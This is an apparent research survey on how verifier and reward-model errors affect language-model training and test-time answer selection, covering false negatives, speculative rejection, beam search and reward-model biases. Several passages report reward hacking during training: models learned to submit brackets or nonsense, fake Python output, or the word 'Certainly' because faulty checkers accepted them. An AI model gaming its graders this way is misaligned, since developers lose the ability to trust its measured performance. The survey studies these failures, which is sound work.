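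A developer could instead train only on problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from another dataset, and the two models scored just 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that leaving out problems with hard-to-check answers also lowers accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also used a small language model to recheck rejected answers. On one mathematics dataset, this raised the trained model's average score from 55.0% to 57.3% and added 25.7% to training time. Longer training with the rule-based checker alone did not close the gap. The score improved even though the small model found only half of the correct answers among the rejects, and 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

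They then fine-tuned the same small model to recheck more accurately. Its recall and precision both improved on a fixed set of answers, but training with it went wrong after about 450 steps because the model being trained had begun to submit a single bracket or a string of nonsense, which the rechecker accepted as correct. The trained model's best score was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone. Another rechecker, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it was not exploited in the same kind of training. Rechecking rejected answers can therefore recover correct ones, but it can also admit wrong ones that the rules would never have passed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate.

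### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Two papers from 2026 conclude that training can tolerate many checking errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, each graded by three unit tests. In their main experiment, they deliberately reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

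Those results are imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and there were only 90 test problems. Reversing a whole group is also a mild error, because it flips the sign of every advantage but keeps the correct answers separate from the wrong ones. If this happens to a share *p* of groups, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, so it keeps the correct sign when *p* is below one half. Reversing individual results did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to about 86% at a 10% error rate. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so an answer wrongly rejected once could pass the next time, whereas a rule-based checker would reject it every time.

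In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied medical, legal and financial questions, where a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3 models with different graders and had three expensive models score the results. A cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, cost 98.8% less to run than the expensive ones and came within one point, on average, of the best grader tested. An even cheaper option cost 99.7% less but fell 2.7 points short on average and 6.2 points short on one set of medical questions.

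The researchers chose these graders after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might do worse. They also never trained a model with the expensive graders, so we can't tell how much quality was lost by using cheaper ones. Some weak graders made models worse, and one left the smallest model well below its untrained score. Agreement with the expensive graders was only a rough guide to how well a grader would work in training. One grader agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 37%, compared with 46% for the model trained with Grok 4.20.

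Neither paper tests a checker that consistently rejects correct mathematics. Gupta and Joshi conclude that differences in the kind of error explain most of the disagreement. Random errors usually slow training, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. They note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen models, which may be unusually tolerant of errors. In one study, a Qwen model still learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

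### One minus both error rates

Suppose a checker rejects correct answers at a false negative rate FNR and accepts wrong ones at a false positive rate FPR. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

*J* = 1 − FNR − FPR.

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and a checker that ignores correctness has a *J* of 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes at the rate

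d*p*/d*t* = −*η* *J* *p*²(1 − *p*)² / *σ*(*p*),

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, so errors affect the speed of learning but not where it ends. If *J* is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments on Python problems with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction at zero.

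False negatives slow training more than the drop in *J* alone would, because they also affect *σ*. With a perfect checker, the rewards become nearly identical once most answers are correct, and dividing by a tiny *σ* amplifies the remaining signal. Random false negatives keep *σ* large. With 10% false negatives and no false positives, *J* is 0.9, which alone would make training take about 11% longer. Solving the equation shows that reducing wrong answers from 50% to 1% actually takes about twice as long as with a perfect checker, and reducing them to 0.1% takes more than five times as long.

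False positives have the same effect when most answers are still wrong. This may explain why, in Gupta and Joshi's Python experiments at a *J* of 0.3, models scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives but 14.6 when they were mostly false positives. Even correct rewards gave a score of only 20.8, so the models were still at the stage where false positives matter more.

Rad and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, but in practice it also depends on the problem. For example, a checker might be perfect on three quarters of problems but reject every answer to the rest because their reference answers are sentences. Its average *J* would be 0.75, which predicts slower learning on all problems. In fact, the model would learn at full speed on the first group and get no direct signal from the second, where *J* is zero, however long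 training continued. Real checkers seem to fall between this example and Rad and colleagues' assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on eight answers to the same problem, although some of this may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

*J* can also change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic and built specific faults into a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX symbol, the model stopped using the symbol and eventually reached nearly the same accuracy as with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers written in English. A model can therefore avoid false negatives caused by its style, but not those caused by a reference answer in a form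 the checker cannot match.

Systematic false positives were worse. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Few answers did at first, so its initial error rate was very low. But the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added it to otherwise normal answers, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy collapsed under a checker that accepted near misses on one side of the correct number, but only levelled off under one that accepted them on both sides and so made more errors. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a team needs to know which answers its checker gets wrong as well as how many.

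### Choosing one answer from 32

Checkers also pick the best of several answers after training, where their errors have a very different effect. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) compared using a checker for training with using it to pick answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and 20.9% of its answers were correct. A perfect checker that picked one answer per question got 77.2% of the questions right, since the rest had no correct answer to pick. Hou then reversed some of the checker's verdicts at random, so that correct answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1, and used the faulty checker both to pick answers and to train the model.

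| Verdicts reversed | Accuracy when choosing from 32 | Share of possible gain kept when choosing | Share kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| 50% | 21.1% | About 0% | Not tested |

Taking the most common answer, which needs no checker, gave 45.5%, so a checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed was worse than none.

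The training figures are rough because only one run with correct rewards was available for comparison, and the 30% results come from a different set of questions. But the contrast is large, partly because training averages thousands of verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas choosing depends on a single answer that happened to score well. Rad and colleagues' equation shows that individual errors weaken the signal even after GRPO's scaling, so Hou's further argument that the scaling exactly removes the average effect of reversed verdicts goes too far.

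Most of the fall from 77.2% to 53.1% comes from false positives. If four of 32 answers to a question are correct, the chance that the faulty checker rejects all four is one in 10,000. But it also accepts about three of the 28 wrong answers, so a random pick from the answers it accepts is correct only 59% of the time.

The published figures imply that false negatives alone could have caused at most about 6 of the 24 points of lost accuracy. If the checker had rejected 10% of correct answers but never accepted a wrong one, it would have failed only on questions where it rejected every correct answer. The 6-point limit assumes that the correct answers, 20.9% of the total, were spread across questions in the least favourable way. A more realistic spread (a beta-binomial distribution fitted to the 20.9% and 77.2%) gives a loss of about 1 point. The same calculation with both kinds of error predicts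 an accuracy of 51%, close to the 53.1% that Hou measured.

Rule-based checkers make the opposite mix of errors. They accept few wrong answers, and the correct answers they reject tend to come from the same problems. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects every correct answer to a tenth of the questions, so it has to pick an answer to each of those questions at random. It loses 10% of correct answers, as before, but accuracy falls by about 6 points instead of 1, and generating more answers to those questions would not help.

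## Stopping unfinished answers early: speculative rejection and verifier-guided search

To choose one answer from 32, a model normally has to finish all 32. Developers can save much of that computing by scoring answers while the model is still writing them and stopping those that look weak. The filter's scores are then based only on the beginning of each answer, known as a prefix. Its rejects are also harder to check than rejected compounds or finished proofs, because a team has to complete a rejected answer before it can tell whether the answer was good.

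### Why a partial score is a weaker proxy

The same opening can lead to a correct solution or to one with an error in the last line. A scorer that reads only the opening can at best estimate the chance of success, so even a perfect scorer will sometimes stop an answer that would have turned out well. Many of these systems score answers with a reward model, a second model trained to score them, often from human preferences. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that developers normally train reward models on complete answers. Unfinished answers therefore differ from the training data, which can make them harder to score.

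*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to show how the link between partial and final scores weakens the earlier an answer is scored. In the model, each token (a word or part of a word) adds an independent random amount to the final score. After τ of *L* tokens, the correlation between the score so far and the final score is √(τ/*L*). The correlation is 0.5 after a quarter of the answer and reaches 0.8 after 64% of it.

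The earlier formula for the best of 100 outputs implies that a filter that keeps ten of 100 unfinished answers will retain the eventual top scorer only about half the time if it runs a quarter of the way through, and 31% of the time if it runs a tenth of the way through. The top scorer may not be the best answer, because the final score is only a proxy for quality. If the final score has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, the score a quarter of the way through has a correlation of only 0.35, assuming it holds no information about quality that the final score lacks.

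### Speculative Rejection

The simplest way to use a reward model is Best-of-N: generate *N* answers and return the one with the highest score. Unfinished answers take up little memory on the GPU, the chip that runs the model, so most of the memory sits empty at first. Sun and colleagues fill it with extra answers. Their method, Speculative Rejection, works as follows:

1. Start a very large batch of answers to one prompt, for example 5,000, which is far more than the GPU could hold if all of them ran to full length.
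2. Write them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score every unfinished answer with the reward model.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction, α, and continue with the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 each time the memory fills, then return the finished answer with the highest score.

With α at 0.5, each cut stops half of the remaining answers, so five cuts reduce 5,000 answers to about 156. This is a form of successive halving, which a later section covers. A higher α stops more answers at each cut and lowers the final score, while a lower α takes slightly longer.

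Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With Llama-3-8B as the generator, the method on one GPU reached a reward score that Best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach in about the same time. One GPU could hold 120 full answers, so the method matched Best-of-N with between 1,920 and 3,840 full answers.

The eventual best answer survives only if its partial score reaches the cutoff at every cut, so the risk of losing it compounds, as in a drug pipeline. In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a prompt and scored them after 256 tokens. The eventual winner had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every answer below that score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the winner, but nobody can set that cutoff in advance without knowing which answer will win. They also expect the link between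 partial and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt, so a rejection fraction that is safe for one prompt may be too harsh for another.

In this test, a loss means a lower final score from the reward model. Stopping a correct answer that the reward model would have ranked low therefore doesn't count as a loss, while stopping a bad answer that it would have ranked first does, even though the user is better off. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo compare the chosen answers with those from Best-of-120, using a different reward model for selection.

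| Generator | Win rate, best of 3,840 | Win rate, Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

Speculative Rejection did better on average but worse with Mistral-7B, and with so few prompts a gap of several points may be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences also do not measure correctness.

### Cutting partway through a step

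Cheshmi and colleagues applied the same idea to beam search, which builds solutions one reasoning step at a time. The model writes several possible next steps, a scorer ranks them, and only the unfinished solutions with the best steps, called beams, continue. The scorer is usually a process reward model, which judges individual steps. The standard method scores each step after it is complete. Cheshmi and colleagues instead score each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and the model completes only the best quarter. "Partial" here means part of one step, and the "final" score is the reward model's score for the whole step, not the whole answer.

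They assume that the final score *F* depends on the partial score *P* through an increasing function plus random noise, *F* = *g*(*P*) + *η*. They also assume that the noise is independent between beams and rarely extreme, and that the expected partial scores put the beams in the same order as the expected final scores. With *N* beams, the chance of discarding the one with the best final score is then at most

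(*N* − 1) · exp(−Δ² / 4σ²),

where σ is the size of the noise and Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best beam and any other.

This bound is reassuring only when the gap is large. With 64 beams, it is above 100% unless Δ is more than four times σ, and it falls below 1% only when Δ reaches about six times σ. The real risk is lower, because one rival with a better partial score isn't enough to eliminate the best beam when 16 survive. A bigger weakness is that the proof's assumption about order fails when a beam starts badly and finishes best, so the proof does not cover the answers that an early cut is most likely to lose.

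Partial scores predicted final scores fairly well. Halfway through a step, the correlation was about 0.79 for one reward model and 0.85 for another, compared with 0.71 in the toy model. The paper says the method reduced computing by a factor of 1.4 to 9 "without degrading final performance", but its detailed results are more mixed. The table shows accuracy with 16 beams on two sets of mathematics problems.

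| Generator, test and reward model | Standard | Cut at 32 tokens | Cut at 64 | Cut at 128 | Computing reduced at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SAT-MATH, MathShepherd | 39.6% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 39.1% | 4.0 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SAT-MATH, Skywork | 42.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% | 37.2% | 2.6 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500, MathShepherd | 49.1% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SAT-MATH, MathShepherd | 46.3% | 45.6% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 6.5 times |
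| Qwen2.5-3B, SAT-MATH, Skywork | 44.5% | 45.2% | 47.9% | 51.8% | 4.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500, MathShepherd | 54.1% | 51.4% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 2.0 times |

A cut at 32 tokens lowered accuracy in five of the six rows. Later cuts were usually safer, although Llama lost more than five points with the Skywork reward model at 128 tokens, and eight with only four beams.

Qwen's gains are harder to explain. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that dropping weak beams early makes room for new ones, but their method keeps the same number of beams per step as the standard method. The standard method also keeps the steps with the highest complete scores, so an early cut should do no better by the reward model's scores. Higher accuracy therefore suggests that the complete scores were also misleading, and that dropping steps that would have scored higher sometimes led to more correct answers.

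### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model simply writes independent solutions from start to finish. Their search has four steps:

1. The model writes *K* candidates for the first step of a solution.
2. A verifier scores all *K*, and the *b* highest-scoring ones survive.
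3. The model writes *K*/*b* possible next steps for each survivor, which makes *K* candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all *b* solutions are complete.

In the main comparison, *K*/*b* was 8, so a search that returned 32 solutions chose among 256 candidates at every step. The researchers tried two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer, and a process reward model scores its steps for correctness.

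The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. A later judge can't select a correct answer for a larger share of problems than this, so coverage matters most when the judge is nearly perfect, as when a computer can check a proof. It is less informative about a system that has to pick one answer with an unreliable scorer.

The next table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH problems. Level 5 is the hardest. For the last row, the training data excluded level 5 problems, so those problems were less familiar to both the generator and the verifier.

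| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling in every comparison when returning one solution, but worse in all of them when returning 32. Its coverage rose much more slowly than repeated sampling's as the number of solutions increased. The process reward model may have done worse partly because its training data was noisy and lacked labels for some steps.

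Comparing methods by the number of finished solutions also favors search, which generates about eight candidate steps for every one it keeps. A search that returns one solution therefore produces roughly as much text as eight independent samples. With the outcome value model on MATH, repeated sampling had caught up with search by the time each method had produced four solutions. For the same amount of text, repeated sampling would probably have had better coverage even when search returned only one solution, although a user would then need a way to pick the correct solution out of eight.

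These were small models, Mistral 7B from 2023 and DeepSeekMath 7B from 2024, and the size of the reversal may differ in current models, which are far stronger. But the reason for the reversal is general. Each independent sample can use a different approach, whereas 32 surviving beams may all descend from a few early steps that happened to get high verifier scores.

### How often selection was to blame

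A search can fail because the model never writes a promising step or because the verifier discards every promising step. Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in problems left unsolved by searches that used the outcome value model and kept eight of 64 candidates at each cut. They attributed 77.1% to 88.6% of the failures to the verifier's selection, depending on the model and the problems.

This required them to decide which partial solutions were worth keeping. They had the model complete each one several times, four times for GSM8K school problems and 16 times for MATH, and counted it as a valid path if any completion reached the correct answer. This method can reject useful partial solutions and accept faulty ones. A partial solution that leads to the right answer 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, while faulty reasoning counts as valid if it reaches the right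 answer by luck.

The definition also favours the generator. On MATH, each step has 64 candidates with 16 completions each, or 1,024 completions in total. Even if each completion has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, at least one candidate will count as valid 64% of the time. Some failures attributed to selection may therefore be cases where the verifier had to choose among 64 nearly hopeless candidates.

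### Why a larger pool can make selection worse

Yu and colleagues also increased the number of candidates but still kept only eight. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain a valid path.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer an explanation. Suppose that one of *n* candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that the scorer adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise. The wrong ones get *n* − 1 draws between them, and the luckiest gains roughly σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). Once that bonus exceeds Δ, the top score is likely to belong to a wrong candidate. The largest useful pool is therefore about

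1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is eight candidates if Δ is twice σ and 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer can justify a much larger pool. These limits are conservative, because more than one candidate may be correct and a correct one only has to be among the survivors, not rank first.

The researchers tested this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran otherwise identical searches with two scorers, the model's own confidence in its text and a process reward model. With four beams and 16 candidates per step, the confidence score lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The process reward model raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

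Those gains do not contradict the reversal Yu and colleagues found. Dalal and colleagues used at most four beams, and they compared search with a single answer rather than many independent ones.

### Which answers are at risk

**Slow starters.** A solution may begin by exploring an idea that only becomes useful later. Cheshmi and colleagues note that many of Qwen's long, exploratory solutions look weak after 32 to 64 tokens, although some would eventually succeed. A related problem arises with scorers that check only whether each step is correct. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, observe that a step that merely restates the question can score highly because it contains no mistakes. The search can then keep a solution that makes no progress and discard one that takes a real step forward with some risk of error.

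**Unusual first steps.** Yu and colleagues found that verifiers failed most often when few of the candidates were valid. Chance explains part of this. Keeping eight of 64 paths at random would discard a single valid path 87.5% of the time, but would discard all of 16 valid paths only 9% of the time. If most of the model's attempts begin with the same wrong step, the rare attempt that begins differently is easily discarded. The evidence that verifiers score unusual steps too low is less direct, because none of these studies sorted the rejected steps by how unusual they were.

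**Hard or unfamiliar problems.** Fadeeva and colleagues tested a verifier trained on data from MATH on other subjects, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator. One version of beam search used the verifier's step scores, and another used a model trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the correct answer. The table compares both with a single answer, a weighted vote among 25 complete answers, and the researchers' own method, which accepts steps partly at random.

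| Test | One answer | Beam search, step scores | Beam search, predicted success | Vote among 25 complete answers | Random acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 38.0% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 64.5% |
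| Average | 47.9% | 46.0% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 63.1% |

Search with step scores did better than a single answer on both mathematics tests and worse on the other three. On MATH, it generated about 34 times as much text as a single answer. In a smaller experiment, its results on OlympiadBench and ScienceQA began to worsen as its budget grew, while beam search stayed competitive on MATH.

Reasoning models also abandon lines of thought without a separate verifier. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks these decisions in long chains of thought. In the 24 Game, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, 6.9% of abandoned branches contained the solution found in the same chain of thought. This figure excludes solutions that a model would have reached if it had continued an abandoned branch.

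### Cutting 64 chains of thought to eight

In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping on stronger reasoning models. Each model began 64 chains of thought per problem, and a filter kept eight of them after 2,048 tokens. That cutoff is about a fifth of the average chain length for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. The table gives the average accuracy of the chains that finished.

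| Contest | No pruning | Separate judge model | Model's own confidence | Trained internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0% | 69.2% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0% | 66.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% |

A random cut would leave average accuracy unchanged, so the separate judge did worse than chance on three of the four contests. But each contest has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The trained signal did best throughout. It comes from a small add-on trained to predict, from the reasoning model's internal state, how many of 32 continuations from the same point would succeed.

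These results measure the filter's precision, but we can also use them to calculate its recall. On an average AIME 2025 problem, about 45 of the 64 chains would have reached the correct answer. With the trained signal, the filter kept eight chains, and six of them reached the correct answer. It therefore discarded about 87% of the correct chains. Even a perfect filter that kept only eight chains would have discarded 82% of the correct ones.

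That hardly matters when most chains are correct, since a majority vote among the survivors can still give the right answer. It matters more when only three of the 64 would succeed. A random cut to eight loses all three 67% of the time, and average accuracy doesn't show how often a trained filter does so. A majority vote would probably have missed the right answer anyway, but a strong judge such as a proof checker could have found it among the 64.

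Bi and colleagues also entered a contest of 50 problems with GPT-OSS-120B and a set of tools, limited to one GPU and five hours. The system scored 39 without pruning, 42 when it cut 24 chains to eight, and 43 when it cut 16 to eight. This suggests that pruning can help a larger model when computing is the main constraint, but a one-point difference in one contest is weak evidence about which cut is better.

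### Losing fewer good answers

The most obvious remedy is to keep more candidates at each cut. When Yu and colleagues kept more first steps, the gap between their verifiers and a perfect selector narrowed, but it was still substantial when they kept 16.

Waiting longer before discarding chains also helps. As Bi and colleagues lengthened the prefix, the best share of chains to keep shrank. According to their fitted curve, doubling the prefix length allows a cut about 1.3 times as severe for the same computing budget. The extra tokens cost money, so the best time to cut depends on the likely length of the finished answers.

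A team can also rely less on the verifier's ranking. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict cut with random selection that favored higher-scoring candidates. In a separate experiment, they completed each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the result. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of cuts that kept at least one valid path.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
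|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that strongly favours high scores | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Lottery that barely favours them | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score one complete version | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

In the second lottery, a candidate with a score of 1 has only about 10% better odds than one with a score of 0. The choice of eight was therefore nearly random, yet it kept a valid path more often than the verifier's top eight did. One likely reason is that the top eight resemble one another, so they are often all wrong. The last row supports the idea that scores for partial answers are less reliable, because the same verifier chose better when given just one possible ending. But these figures are for individual cuts, and Yu and colleagues did not report whether the changes led whole searches to solve more problems.

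Experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that randomness does help a whole search. Their method builds five solutions separately. It proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps by a weighted random draw. The method never drops one solution to make room for another, so one high-scoring mistake cannot displace the rest. It chooses the final answer by majority vote.

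Using step scores alone, ordinary beam search averaged 46.0% across the five tests. A majority vote among its finished beams raised the average to 57.0%, and the random method reached 61.0% to 61.8% with the same scores. Most of the improvement therefore came from voting instead of choosing the answer the verifier scored highest, and random acceptance added another four or five points. The generators had at most four billion parameters, so the gains may differ for larger models.

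*Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the top half of a batch of answers, discards roughly the bottom 30%, and repairs the rest instead of rejecting them. To repair an answer, it keeps everything before the first point where the reward score falls and has the model write a new ending with more randomness. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.4% accuracy on MATH500 with ten candidates and 64.0% with 100. The method matched Best-of-N with far fewer tokens, and it beat Speculative Rejection when the computing budget was small.

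In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, every repaired answer ranked high enough to keep. According to the researchers' formula, rejection alone would have needed 1.28 to 1.36 times as many samples for the same chance of an acceptable answer. "Acceptable" here means ranked highly by the reward model, so neither the formula nor the success rate guarantees more correct answers.

A poor reward model can also score the repairs wrongly. Pu and colleagues used a noisier reward model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy was 29.7% when each repaired answer had to compete with all the others and 32.4% when it only had to beat its own earlier version. These percentages are consistent with a test of 148 questions, so the difference would be four questions. Repair also keeps the beginning of an answer and replaces the end, which suits answers that start well and then go wrong. For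 answers that start poorly but improve, a later cut is more likely to help.

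## Which good answers reward models score too low

A reward model that scores only finished answers doesn't have to guess how a partial answer will turn out, but it can still score a good answer too low. Researchers have measured this for answers that express doubt, contradict the user, are of unusual length, or use African American English. These losses are systematic, like the rejection of correct mathematics written in unexpected notation, so generating more answers of the same kind does little to prevent them.

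### Learning a score from choices

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one an annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores predict that each answer wins half the time, and a one-point lead for A predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

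*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry model assumes every answer has a single fixed value and that annotators disagree only because each adds a random personal bias. The model therefore treats a lasting difference in taste as noise around one true ranking.

Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer a familiar phrasing and 45% prefer a fresh one. A reward model scores the familiar answer 0.2 points higher, which correctly reflects the 55% chance that a random annotator would choose it. But a filter that keeps only the higher-scoring answer will discard the fresh one every time, even though nearly half of annotators prefer it.

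Annotators may prefer familiar answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this "typicality bias" as the reason for Verbalized Sampling, a method that prompts a model to list several answers with their probabilities instead of giving its most typical one. A reward model trained on annotators' choices would learn the same preference. It is also trained on few comparisons that involve rare kinds of answer, so its scores for them depend more on extrapolation.

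### Answers that admit doubt

Hedging a correct answer has the largest measured effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, including school mathematics and general knowledge. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer as a plain statement. On average, the reward models ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often than when both were plain statements.

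In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test, the confident wrong answer scored higher more often than the hedged correct one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of the mathematics comparisons.

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. But the penalty often outweighs correctness, and it also applies when doubt is justified. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7% of the time.

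Earlier work also found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the high ratings, whether the answer was good or bad. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model favoured plain statements over any comment on confidence, with average rewards of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged statements.

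Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They subtracted a reward model's average internal state when processing plain answers from its average state when processing hedged ones, then deleted that direction from the internal state before computing the score. The effect of hedging then ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The drawback was that when the four newer reward models had ranked the correct answer first, they now scored its plain version above its hedged version in only 56% to 77% of cases, where before they had nearly always done so.

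### Long answers and unwelcome ones

Fein and colleagues tested how length affects reward models' scores on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution (about 171 words on average), a wrong one (about 184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column shows how often the model favoured agreeing with the user in a separate test, where the user suggested a wrong answer. That test used only questions for which the model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user.

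| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging | Correct solution wins, normal length | Correct solution wins, padded | Favours user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
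| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers, so it scored correct solutions of normal length too low. The other four reward models were biased against long answers and sometimes ranked a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A team that replaces an old reward model with a new one may therefore lose different good answers without losing fewer of them.

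Length bias does more harm when the candidates differ more in length. In a more realistic test, a language model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the reward model chose one. Removing the bias raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, because one model's solutions to the same problem tend to be similar in length.

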